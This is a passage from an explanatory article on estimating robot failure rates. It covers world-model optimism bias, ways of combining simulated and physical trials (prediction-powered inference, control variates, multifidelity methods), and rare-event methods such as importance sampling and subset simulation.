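Zhao and colleagues warn about small samples that contain no failures, and they also point out that the normal approximation breaks down when failures are rare. Failing the test is still good evidence that the simulator is wrong or the sample is unrepresentative. They say that engineers also need evidence about the quality of a simulator's physical models and how it was developed to argue that it is faithful. They hope to replace the test with a Bayesian one, which might require a 95% probability that the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated one. This would also suit safety work better, because a simulator that overestimates the failure rate could still pass.

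### Why learned simulators overestimate success

A **learned world model** is a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. The video-generating simulators described earlier are examples. They are trained mostly on successful demonstrations, in which a robot that reaches for a cup nearly always ends up holding it. Because the network can predict how most of these videos end from the first image, it may learn to rely too little on the robot's movements.

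*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines optimism bias as the share of failing action sequences for which the model predicts success. The study tested 12 model configurations with faults such as a weak grip or an early release, and found the bias to be widespread. Better-looking video did not guarantee accuracy.

A little algebra shows what optimism does to a failure rate. Let *m* be the share of real failures that the simulator misses, and *f* the share of real successes that it turns into false alarms. If *r* is the real failure probability, the simulated one is

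*s* = *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*.

With *m* = 90% and *f* = 0, real failure probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% become simulated probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%. A simulator that misses nine failures in ten can therefore still rank every version correctly. If *m* and *f* are the same for every version, the simulated ranking matches the real one as long as *m* + *f* is less than 1.

Some world models can barely distinguish failures from successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, then executed them in the LIBERO physics simulator and on a real robot arm to find out which ones failed. In one set of LIBERO tasks, a publicly released world model scored 79% of 484 failing sequences as successes and 31% of 1,196 successful ones as failures, so it predicted success more often for the failing sequences. Its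 average score was almost the same for both groups, at 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for the successes.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on altered actions with known outcomes. The share of missed failures fell to 30%, but the share of false alarms rose to 38%. By the formula, a policy that never failed would still appear to fail 38% of the time. In another set of LIBERO tasks, the original model missed only 2.5% of failures, but it scored nearly every successful run as a failure, so its low miss rate is not evidence that it could tell failures from successes.

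On the real arm, the comparison used 30 failed attempts to pick up and place a cup. For 27 of them, a model trained only on successes produced final images closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Training on failures cut this to 10. The image comparison seems to overcount predicted successes. When three people watched half of the predictions, they judged that an earlier version of the success-trained model showed success in 8 of 15, while the image comparison had counted 13. They judged that the model trained on failures showed no successes. All 30 attempts came from one robot and one task.

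Models can also overestimate success when whole policies run inside them. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several competition entries with real robots and found that the entries often overestimated success. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared two world models with a conventional simulator and found that both overestimated success most for the weakest policies. The formula predicts this pattern because a policy that fails more often has more failures for the model to miss. The gaps between policies therefore look smaller than they are, and adding the same number of points to every failure rate won't correct them.

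### Failing for the wrong reasons

Simulated and real failure rates can also match even when the causes of failure differ. Suppose the real arm drops 4% of packages because its suction cups are worn, and the simulated arm fails on 4% because it can't find a place to grip. An engineer who trusted the simulator would rewrite the gripping software and leave the worn cups in place.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, measured how well seven learned world models reproduce the ways in which policies fail. A physics simulator called RoboTwin stood in for reality. Five policies each attempted 20 tasks 50 times, for a total of 5,000 runs. Experts then sorted the failures into planning errors, such as choosing the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. For each policy and task, the error is

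½ (|*P* − *P′*| + |*E* − *E′*|),

where *P* and *E* are the shares of all runs that ended in planning and execution failures in RoboTwin, and *P′* and *E′* are the same shares in the world model.

The average error ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The error between two runs of RoboTwin was 6.1 points, so chance explains only part of the discrepancy.

The model that best reproduced the policies' relative success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 with RoboTwin. Its correlation for the stage at which policies failed was only 0.05. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of RoboTwin runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, those figures were 6% and 46%.

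Zhang and colleagues also selected 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply, and the models understated the difference in 95% of comparisons. Turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. Choosing pairs with large differences leaves more room to understate than to overstate, so the figure would probably be lower than 95% in ordinary scenes.

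World models can also be too pessimistic. In a LIBERO task that began with grasping a can of soup, three policies failed at the grasp in 18% to 36% of runs, but DreamDojo predicted failure there in at least 98%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested six of the models against 400 physical runs by a humanoid robot that swept up trash and collected clothes. The average errors in the two failure types ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 points. They didn't repeat the physical runs to measure how much the robot's results vary, so some of this error could be due to chance.

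### Errors that cancel

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce optimism by training a world model on altered actions. They had no recordings of what those actions would do, so they trained a second network to detect impossible events, such as an object rising after the gripper has missed it. They then trained the world model to avoid videos that this network gave low scores. On 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

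The researchers then compared the new model with an older one, Ctrl-World, on 240 runs in RoboTwin. The runs covered 24 combinations of four policies, three tasks and two visual settings, with ten runs of each combination. Each model predicted a video of the run from the actions the policy had taken, and people judged whether the video showed a success.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
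| Missed failures | 26 | 12 |
| False alarms | 13 | 11 |
| Runs with the wrong outcome | 39 (16.3%) | 23 (9.6%) |
| Mean absolute error over the 24 combinations | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

DreamTrue was better on every line, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on altered actions.

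The last three lines describe the same mistakes at different levels of averaging. DreamTrue got 23 of the 240 runs wrong, with 12 missed failures and 11 false alarms. Some of these cancelled within each combination of policy, task and setting, which left a total error equivalent to 17 runs. Over all 240 runs, all but one cancelled.

This cancellation depends on how often the policies fail. DreamTrue missed 8.3% of the 144 real failures and raised false alarms on 11.5% of the 96 real successes. At those error rates, the misses and false alarms cancel only when about 58% of runs fail, and in this test 60% did. For a policy that failed on 2% of its runs, the same error rates would give a predicted failure rate of about 13%, mostly from false alarms. Engineers who want to use a simulator for a reliable robot therefore need to check its predicted failure rates on similarly reliable robots.

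## How can simulations and a few physical trials be combined into one estimate?

A simulator that gets the failure rate wrong can still make physical trials more informative. Suppose the warehouse engineers have improved their simulator. They run 60 new paired trials and get this:

| | Real arm succeeds | Real arm fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated arm succeeds** | 53 | 1 |
| **Simulated arm fails** | 2 | 4 |

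The real arm fails 5 times (8.3%) and the simulated arm 6 times (10%). The engineers also simulate 2,000 other picks from the same operational distribution, and 140 (7%) fail.

The combined estimate is the simulated failure rate of 7% plus the average real-minus-simulated difference in the pairs. That difference is (5 − 6)/60, or −1.7 percentage points, so the combined estimate is 5.3%.

This estimate is well below the real arm's 8.3% failure rate because the 60 packages seem to have been unusually awkward. The simulated arm failed on 10% of them but only 7% of the larger set, so the estimate subtracts the three-point difference.

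Write *Y* for the real outcome of a pick (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), *F* for the simulated outcome of the same pick, *n* for the number of pairs and *N* for the number of extra simulations. The estimate is

(average of *F* over the *N* simulations) + (average of *Y* − *F* over the *n* pairs).

This is the basic form of **prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine machine-learning predictions with a few real measurements. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already had the same formula, called the "difference estimator".

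The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, provided the pairs and the extra simulations come from the same distribution of conditions. The first average has an expected value of *s*, the simulator's failure probability, and the second has an expected value of *r* − *s*, where *r* is the real failure probability, so their sum has an expected value of *r*.

A coin would make the estimate much less precise, though. The variance of the estimate is

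Var(*Y* − *F*)/*n* + Var(*F*)/*N*,

compared with Var(*Y*)/*n* for the real trials alone. With plenty of simulations the second term nearly vanishes, so the simulator helps only if the difference *Y* − *F* varies less than *Y* does. In the example those variances are 0.050 and 0.076. The standard error falls from 3.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which makes the 60 pairs worth about 89 ordinary trials. Coin flips would make them worth 14.

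When failures are uncommon, an easier test is that the simulator helps if its correctly predicted failures outnumber its false alarms. This works because Var(*Y* − *F*) is roughly the share of pairs that disagree, Var(*Y*) is roughly the share in which the real arm fails, and missed failures count towards both. Here the simulator predicted 4 failures correctly and raised 2 false alarms, so it helps. The engineers' old simulator predicted 1 failure correctly and raised 3 false alarms, so using it this way would have made the estimate from 60 trials only as precise as one from 37 trials alone.

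### Choosing how much weight the simulator gets

Engineers can avoid that loss by scaling the correction. The method of **control variates** uses the estimate

(average of *Y* over the pairs) + β × (average of *F* over the simulations − average of *F* over the pairs).

Setting β to 1 gives the estimator above, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. Any β chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the expected difference between the two simulated averages is zero.

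With unlimited simulations, the variance is

(Var(*Y*) − 2β Cov(*Y*, *F*) + β² Var(*F*))/*n*.

The variance of the combined estimate is smallest when β = Cov(*Y*, *F*)/Var(*F*), where it equals (1 − ρ²) Var(*Y*)/*n*. Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across paired trials of one system, not the correlation across policies that simulator studies usually report. The *n* pairs then give the same precision as *n*/(1 − ρ²) ordinary physical trials, an ideal gain of 1/(1 − ρ²). *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with *N* simulations, ρ² in these formulas shrinks to ρ² × *N*/(*N* + *n*) and the best β shrinks by the same factor.

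In the arm example, ρ is 0.70 and the best β is 0.63. The estimate becomes 8.3% + 0.63 × (7% − 10%) = 6.4%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The 60 pairs give the same precision as about 115 physical trials alone.

| Correlation | Worth of 60 pairs, unlimited simulations | Worth of 60 pairs, 2,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 66 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 79 |
| 0.7 | 118 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 316 | 281 |
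| 0.99 | 3,015 | 1,238 |

A correlation of 0.5 sounds respectable but adds only 20 trials. Doubling the worth of the physical trials takes a correlation of 0.71.

The engineers have to estimate β from the same few pairs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats a well-known guarantee that the tuned method never has a larger variance than the real data alone, but the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the number of pairs grows without limit. Mani and colleagues calculated that with *n* pairs of normally distributed data, the tuned estimate beats the plain average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.13 for 60 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Below that threshold the variance rises only slightly, by less than 2% with 60 pairs and a useless simulator.

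The effect on confidence intervals can be worse. If engineers use the same pairs to choose β and to calculate the error, the calculated variance is always smaller than it would be for the real data alone, even when the true error is larger. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that intervals based on 20 labelled examples contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did. They recommend splitting the pairs in half and using each half to choose β for the other. For normally distributed data, splitting raises the correlation needed to 0.19 for 60 pairs and 0.35 for 20.

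### Several simulators at different prices

With several simulators, *R*² replaces ρ². *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (Pham and Gorodetsky, 2021) calculates it from the correlations of the simulators with reality and with each other. Suppose two simulators each have a correlation of 0.6 with the real arm. Either one alone makes a physical trial as informative as 1.56 trials without a simulator. Using both raises this to 2.5 trials if the correlation between the simulators is 0.2, but only to 1.6 if it is 0.9, because their errors are then nearly the same. A second simulator is therefore more useful if it is built in a different way from the first.

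**Multifidelity** methods combine models that differ in speed and accuracy. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes one such method, which divides a fixed amount of computing time among the models to minimise the error. Engineers developed these methods to replace slow simulations with fast ones, but a physical trial can take the place of the slowest model.

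Number the physical trial 0 and the simulators 1 to *L*, in order of decreasing correlation with it, and write *c* for the cost of one run. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, give the variance under the best division of the budget, relative to spending it all on physical trials:

(Σ √((*c*ᵢ/*c*₀) × (ρᵢ² − ρᵢ₊₁²)))²,

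where the sum runs from 0 to *L*, ρ₀ is 1 and the correlation after the last simulator is 0.

Say a physical pick costs $10, a detailed simulation with a correlation of 0.9 costs 10 cents, and a crude one with a correlation of 0.7 costs a tenth of a cent. The formula gives

(√0.19 + √(0.01 × 0.32) + √(0.0001 × 0.49))² = 0.25,

so the money goes four times as far. With the $600 that 60 physical picks would cost, the engineers should run about 52 physical picks, 680 detailed simulations and 8,400 crude ones. Without the crude simulator the gain would be 3.6, and without the detailed one 1.9. These figures assume that the engineers already know the correlations. If they don't, they have to spend some of the budget on estimating them.

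### SureSim and a table of toy food

Badithela and colleagues used prediction-powered inference in their experiment with the laboratory robot arm, and called their method SureSim. They tested two policies. One had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model, after extra training on seven objects. Runs could receive partial credit, such as half marks for a successful grasp.

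The team added about 2,100 simulated objects from a public library to the roughly 120 real ones, which were mostly toy kitchen items. They repeatedly drew 60 pairs at random from their results and compared SureSim's 90% confidence intervals with intervals from the real scores alone. For the tomato policy, each real score was the average of five physical runs with one object, so 60 pairs represent 300 runs. The ideal saving in the table equals ρ² and is the share of physical trials that a perfectly tuned estimator with unlimited simulations would make unnecessary.

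| | Correlation | Variance of real score | Variance of difference | Ideal saving | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 52% | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 35% | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | under 1% | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16, about half the reduction that the correlation suggests. Neither SureSim's fixed β of 1 nor the limited number of simulations explains much of the shortfall. The variance of the real score is 1.9 times that of the difference between real and simulated scores, which is about as high a ratio as any β could achieve at this correlation. With 700 simulations, the variance of the estimate should still be about 44% lower than with real scores alone. If the interval had narrowed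 in proportion to the standard error, its width would have been about 0.14.

Most of the shortfall comes from the interval's guarantee. SureSim uses Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method, whose intervals have to allow for extreme scores that haven't appeared in the sample. A real score lies between 0 and 1, but a real-minus-simulated difference can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. SureSim also multiplies each difference by nearly 13, because only 60 of the 760 cases have a real result. Both widen the range of possible values, which makes the interval wider. In the π0 test, the interval had stopped narrowing by about 500 simulations, so adding more wouldn't have helped much.

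The two π0 tests used the same policy, robot and simulator, and differed only in that the second left out the hardest starting position. The policy's average real score rose from 0.83 to 0.98, so there were hardly any failures left to predict, and the correlation disappeared. A correlation measured on a difficult mix of conditions may therefore be of little use for predicting the gain on an easy one.

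SureSim's guarantee also depends on the extra simulated objects being similar to the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had to assume this because nobody has a large library of real objects with matching 3D models. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. If the extra objects were harder, the combined estimate is about 0.05 too low for the real objects.

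### 138 drives worth 807

Luo and colleagues had a much better simulator for their problem. It reconstructs real driving scenes from sensor logs and replays them with the same driving software. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with their reconstructions, simulated 781 more, and estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995. An equally precise estimate from real drives alone would have required 807 drives.

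With unlimited simulations, the same correlation would have made the 138 drives as informative as nearly 14,000. Having only 781 simulations limited the gain here, because even a perfect simulator can't provide more information than real results for all 919 scenes would.

The method did little for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues compared how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 real runs and in simulations of those runs, and the correlation was only 0.07. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, at which 145 pairs give as precise an estimate as 200 real runs alone. But the training had used another 50 pairs, so the total saving was about five real runs.

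Badithela and colleagues object that control-variate intervals can be too narrow when there are few pairs. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the pairs and use it in a standard formula such as Chebyshev's inequality. The result is valid only if the estimate is at least as large as the true variance, which a small sample can easily underestimate. In tests on artificial data with 100 pairs and a known true mean, Badithela and colleagues found that the intervals missed the mean too often as the number of simulations grew. With one exception, at 99% confidence, this happened in exactly the settings where control variates gave narrower intervals than SureSim. They didn't test the driving data, so the figure of 807 may well be sound, but it is a comparison of estimated variances and doesn't measure how often the intervals would contain the true value.

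Small experiments can also exaggerate the benefit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who developed the robot-testing framework MetaFine, measured the success rate of a grasping policy in three sets of 20 paired trials. The real trials alone gave estimates from 55% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Prediction-powered inference cut the standard deviation to 2.6 points and moved the 55% estimate to 66%, close to the 65% found in a larger real sample. However, the simulated and real outcomes differed in 19 of the 60 pairs, which gives a correlation of about 0.32. At that correlation, even the best β would reduce the standard deviation by only about 5%. Most of the improvement was probably due to chance, since each standard deviation was calculated from only three estimates.

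### Betting on the next trial

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), the estimate is a weighted average of real outcomes only, and simulators determine the weights.

The method keeps a running estimate τ and a bank of simulators, each of which predicts an average score and a variance. It gives more weight to simulators that have predicted the real outcomes well so far. Before each physical trial, it bets that the next score will fall on the same side of τ as the bank's combined prediction *m*. The size of the bet is

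*b* = λ|*m* − τ|/*v*, up to a maximum of 1,

where *v* is the bank's combined variance and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly to bet. The final estimate weights each real outcome by its bet. This is a version of the Kelly rule, which gamblers use to make their money grow as fast as possible.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the bank predicts that the warehouse arm fails on 5% of picks, which makes *v* about 0.0475. If the running estimate is 20%, the formula gives more than 1, so the next pick gets full weight. If the running estimate is 6%, the next pick gets a weight of about 0.1. New picks therefore change the estimate very little once it is close to the bank's prediction.

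Mahboob and colleagues argue that a simulator can therefore be "wrong but informative". It doesn't have to match reality trial by trial, as long as it points the estimate in the right direction. They prove that the weighted average has a lower expected squared error than the plain one if and only if

σ²/*n* − Σ *w*ₜ²σₜ² > (Σ *w*ₜβₜ)².

Here σ² is the variance of a real outcome, and *w*ₜ is trial *t*'s share of the total weight. Conditional on *w*ₜ, the outcome has variance σₜ², and its mean differs from the true mean by βₜ. In words, the reduction in variance has to exceed the squared bias.

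This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because if the weights had nothing to do with the outcomes, every σₜ² would equal σ² and unequal weights could only increase the variance. Any gain has to come from how later bets respond to earlier results, which pulls the estimate towards the bank's prediction. That helps if the prediction is close to the truth, but can make the estimate worse if it isn't.

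The tests fit this explanation. An ideal version of the method, which sets its bets using the true mean, consistently beat plain averaging, but it can't be used in practice because the true mean is what the trials are meant to estimate. In a physical test, a small robot arm moved a bucket 102 millimetres, and the team estimated its average placement error from each of 90 sets of 30 trials. The "simulators" were collections of invented probability distributions, with no physics in them. Most collections beat the plain average, especially in the later trials, but one whose distributions leaned towards low values did not. The 90 sets came from only 119 trials and overlapped heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests.

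The team also reconstructed SureSim and compared it with the method on a simulated humanoid robot. With 30 pairs and 20 extra simulations, SureSim did worse than plain averaging. With 3,200 extra simulations, it beat plain averaging and matched the betting method. SureSim needs many simulations because it adds the sampling error of the simulated average to the estimate.

The betting method's imaginary winnings offer a partial check because, by Ville's inequality, they seldom grow large if the bets have no real advantage. But Mahboob and colleagues warn that growing winnings don't give the probability that the estimate beats a plain average. Unlike SureSim, their method also doesn't provide a confidence interval for the quantity being estimated.

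### When none of the pairs contains a failure

All of these methods use the pairs to estimate the simulator's errors, but when failures are rare, the pairs usually contain none. Suppose the real and simulated arms both succeed in all 60 pairs, and the simulated arm fails in 2 of the 2,000 extra simulations. Prediction-powered inference then adds a correction of zero to the simulator's own failure rate, giving an estimate of 0.1%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, even though the pairs can't rule out missed failures in up to 4.9% of picks. If the simulated arm had failed in one pair where the real arm succeeded, the estimate would have been −1.6%, which is impossible for a probability. Control variates can't help, because the correlation between real and simulated failures is undefined when there are no real failures. The betting method would give an estimate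 of zero, because any weighted average of 60 successes gives a failure rate of zero.

When failures are rare, Mani and colleagues' formula implies that the tuned estimator with split pairs does worse than a plain average unless the expected number of paired picks that fail in both simulation and reality is at least about two. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, that requires at least 2,000 physical trials, even with a perfect simulator.

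Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that what matters for a failure probability is how consistently the two models classify the same case as safe or failed. Engineers who instead use the correlation for something they can measure on every run, such as the closest distance to another car, could overestimate the gain. If real and simulated distances followed a joint normal distribution with Luo and colleagues' correlation of 0.995, the correlation between real and simulated one-in-a-thousand close calls would be only about 0.87, and the ideal gain would fall from 100 to 4.

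For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator predicts, multiplied by the share of its predicted failures that are real. If both shares were 90%, and the engineers somehow knew this, 60 physical trials combined with simulation would be as informative as about 316 physical trials alone. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take far more, about 3 million.

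## How do simulators estimate failures too rare to appear by chance?

A simulator can run three million picks more easily than a real arm can, but even that many picks give only a rough estimate of how often a very rare failure occurs. If the simulated arm fails once in a million picks, three million picks will produce about three failures, and another run of the same length could easily produce one or six.

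Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the usual formula for this uncertainty. With *n* independent runs and a failure probability *p*, the standard error of the observed failure rate, as a share of *p*, is

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)).

With plain random sampling, estimating a small failure probability *p* with a relative standard error of 10% takes about *n* = 100/*p* runs. That is 100,000 runs for a probability of one in a thousand and 100 million for one in a million. At one second per run, 100 million runs would take a computer more than three years.

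Several methods reach the same precision with far fewer runs. They all estimate the simulated arm's failure probability, not the real arm's, so if the simulator is wrong about the rare conditions that cause failures, the estimate will be wrong for the real arm.

### Sampling where the failures are

Suppose the conveyor jolts the arm with a strength that follows a standard normal distribution, and the simulated gripper leaves its permitted workspace whenever the jolt exceeds 4. The failure probability is 0.0000317, or about one in 31,600, and plain simulation needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a 10% error.

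**Importance sampling** draws the jolts from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which dangerous jolts are common. It then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Write *f*(*x*) for the probability density of a jolt *x* in actual use and *q*(*x*) for its density under the proposal. The failure probability is the area under *f* over the jolts that cause failure:

*p* = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ (*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) *q*(*x*) d*x*.

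The second integral is an average over jolts drawn from *q*, in which a success counts as 0 and a failure counts as its weight, *w* = *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). So the engineers draw *n* jolts from *q*, run the simulator on each, add up the weights of the failures and divide by *n*. The estimate is unbiased as long as *q* can produce every jolt that causes a failure. Its variance is

(E[*w*²] − *p*²)/*n*,

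where the average E[*w*²] again counts successes as 0.

If the engineers centre the proposal at 4 and keep its standard deviation at 1, about half the runs fail. The weight is e^(8 − 4*x*), which is 0.000335 for a jolt of 4 and 0.0000061 for a jolt of 5. E[*w*²] is about 5.5*p*², so the variance of the estimate is 4.5*p*²/*n*. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 450 runs, 7,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

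Rarer failures need few extra runs, but knowing where to sample is hard. If the arm failed only above 8, the failure probability would be about 6 in 10¹⁶, and estimating it by sampling around 8 would take about 930 runs.

The ideal proposal would draw only jolts that cause failure, in proportion to how often they occur in use, so its density would be *f*(*x*)/*p* for those jolts and 0 for the rest. Every weight would equal *p*, so one run would give *p* exactly. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing *p* and which jolts cause failure.

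The normal curve falls almost exponentially above 4, so drawing jolts from an exponential distribution that starts at 4 and averages 4.25 gives a 10% error from a single run. But if failures actually start at 3.9, the simulator never tries the jolts between 3.9 and 4, and the estimate is a third too low. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) use a proposal with this exponential shape and add some samples on the safe side of the estimated boundary to catch such failures. They tested it on a simulated random process with 4,000 random inputs, at probabilities down to 5 in 10²⁰³. As the event became rarer, the relative error shrank with the new proposal, whereas it grew slowly when they simply centred the proposal on the most likely failure.

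### Learning where to sample

Real simulators can have hundreds of random inputs, and engineers rarely know which combinations cause failures. Adaptive methods search for these combinations, usually using a score for how close each run came to failing, such as the distance left between the gripper and the edge.

The **cross-entropy method** picks a family of possible proposals, such as normal distributions, and looks for the member closest to the ideal one. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(*q\**(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) over inputs drawn from the ideal proposal *q\**. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the closest member is the one whose mean equals the average failing jolt. The first runs contain no failures, so the method approaches them in steps, which Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) set out in *Cross-entropy-based importance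 sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 jolts from the current proposal, starting with the distribution in actual use, and simulate them.
2. Keep the 10% of runs that came closest to failing.
3. Weight these runs by *f*/*q* and fit a new proposal to them.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the runs are failures. Fit the final proposal to those failures and use new runs from it to estimate *p*.

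In the jolt example, the first round keeps jolts above about 1.28, which average 1.75. The second round samples around 1.75 and keeps jolts above 3.04, which have a weighted average of 3.32. The third round samples around 3.32, and a quarter of its jolts exceed 4, with a weighted average of 4.23. Sampling around 4.23 again takes about 450 runs, so the whole procedure takes about 3,450, including 3,000 for the first three rounds.

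**Subset simulation**, a form of multilevel splitting, avoids proposals and weights. As *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) explains, it writes the small probability as a product of larger ones. One jolt in ten exceeds 1.28. Of those, one in ten exceeds 2.33, and the next two steps of this kind lead to 3.09 and 3.72. Of the jolts above 3.72, 31.7% exceed 4, so

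*p* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317 = 0.0000317.

At each level, the engineers keep the most dangerous tenth of their runs and make copies with small random changes, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the threshold. If the runs at each level were independent, getting the error down to 10% would take about 19,000 runs. The real number is higher because copies of the same run resemble each other.

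Splitting also suits failures that develop over time. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies it to communication networks, where a fault may require a long chain of unlucky events. Engineers can copy simulations that have got partway through the chain and continue each copy with new random inputs, instead of waiting for a complete chain.

If each simulator run takes a lot of computing time, engineers can build a **surrogate model**, a statistical approximation of the simulator that runs faster. Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) run the simulator on a few inputs and fit a Gaussian process to the results. The Gaussian process predicts the safety margin for every other input, with an uncertainty for each prediction. They then run the simulator on inputs where the predicted outcome is least certain, and refit the Gaussian process.

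Counting failures in the surrogate alone would be risky. A surrogate that puts the jolt limit at 4.2 instead of 4 gives a failure probability 58% too low, and Dubourg and colleagues say that such errors are often difficult or impossible to quantify. So they use the surrogate only to choose inputs. They draw inputs from a proposal distribution proportional to each input's density in actual use times the surrogate's probability that it fails, then run the simulator to determine whether the chosen inputs fail.

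**Bi-fidelity sampling** does something similar with a crude simulator and a detailed one. In Cheng and Doostan's *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2025), the proposal is

*q*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) e^(−ℓ tanh *h*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *h*(*x*) is the crude model's safety margin, negative for a failure, and ℓ sets how closely the detailed runs follow the crude model. The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and many cheap runs are enough to estimate it. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the proposal never excludes an input completely. With ℓ = 3, it oversamples clear predicted failures by a factor of up to about 400 relative to clear successes. If the crude model puts nearly all inputs well inside the safe region, a failure that it misses gets a weight of about 1, as in plain simulation. A poor crude model therefore wastes detailed runs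 but doesn't bias the estimate.

Some recent methods use **normalizing flows**, neural networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one and can also run in reverse. Kruse and colleagues use a flow to convert the simulator's outcomes into a normal distribution, look for failures there, and convert the results back. In tests that included a cornering racing car and an F-16 pulling out of a dive, the method needed fewer samples and covered the failures better than a direct search. In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) train several flows at once and push them apart, so that the flows spread over different kinds of failure even if the number of kinds isn't known in advance.

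### How a precise estimate can be wrong

If the arm also crossed the opposite edge of its workspace when the jolt was below −4, the failure probability would double to 0.0000633. The proposal centred at 4 produces such a jolt about six times in 10¹⁶ runs, so 450 runs would still give an estimate of about 0.0000317, with a calculated error of 10%.

In theory, that estimate is unbiased, because a jolt of −4 would get a weight of about 26 billion, enough to bring the average up to the right value over an enormous number of repetitions. Aiming half the runs at each edge solves the problem, and 450 runs are enough again, but the engineers have to know that the second edge matters.

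Bad proposals tend to produce estimates that are too low. Li and colleagues use a theorem that gives a critical number of runs, e^*D*, where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. With far fewer runs, the estimate is very likely to be well below the true value, because the few runs that would contribute most of the total haven't happened. When the arm can fail only above 4, the critical number is about 31,600 for plain simulation and about four for the proposal centred at 4.

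Having many inputs makes extreme weights more likely. Suppose the simulator has 400 other inputs that don't affect failure, and the engineers fit the mean of each from 100 failing runs. Each fitted mean will typically be off by a tenth of a standard deviation. One such error multiplies E[*w*²] by only e^0.01, but 400 of them multiply it by e⁴, or about 55, and the number of runs needed rises from 450 to about 30,000. To avoid this, Uribe and colleagues find the few combinations of inputs that affect failure and fit the proposal only to those.

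A common check on the weights is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². It is about 82 for the 450 runs around 4, and would drop to nearly 1 if one weight dominated. But it can't detect a missed kind of failure, because it uses only the sampled runs. It would still be about 82 if there were failures at both edges but all the samples were near only one of them.

Engineers can look for missed failures by relaxing the failure limit until plain simulation produces enough failures to compare with the proposal's estimate. Jolts beyond 3 in either direction occur in 0.27% of runs, so 10,000 plain runs should contain about 27 of them. A proposal aimed at only one edge would give an estimate of half that number. This check works only if the missed failures have milder versions that are common enough to appear in plain runs.

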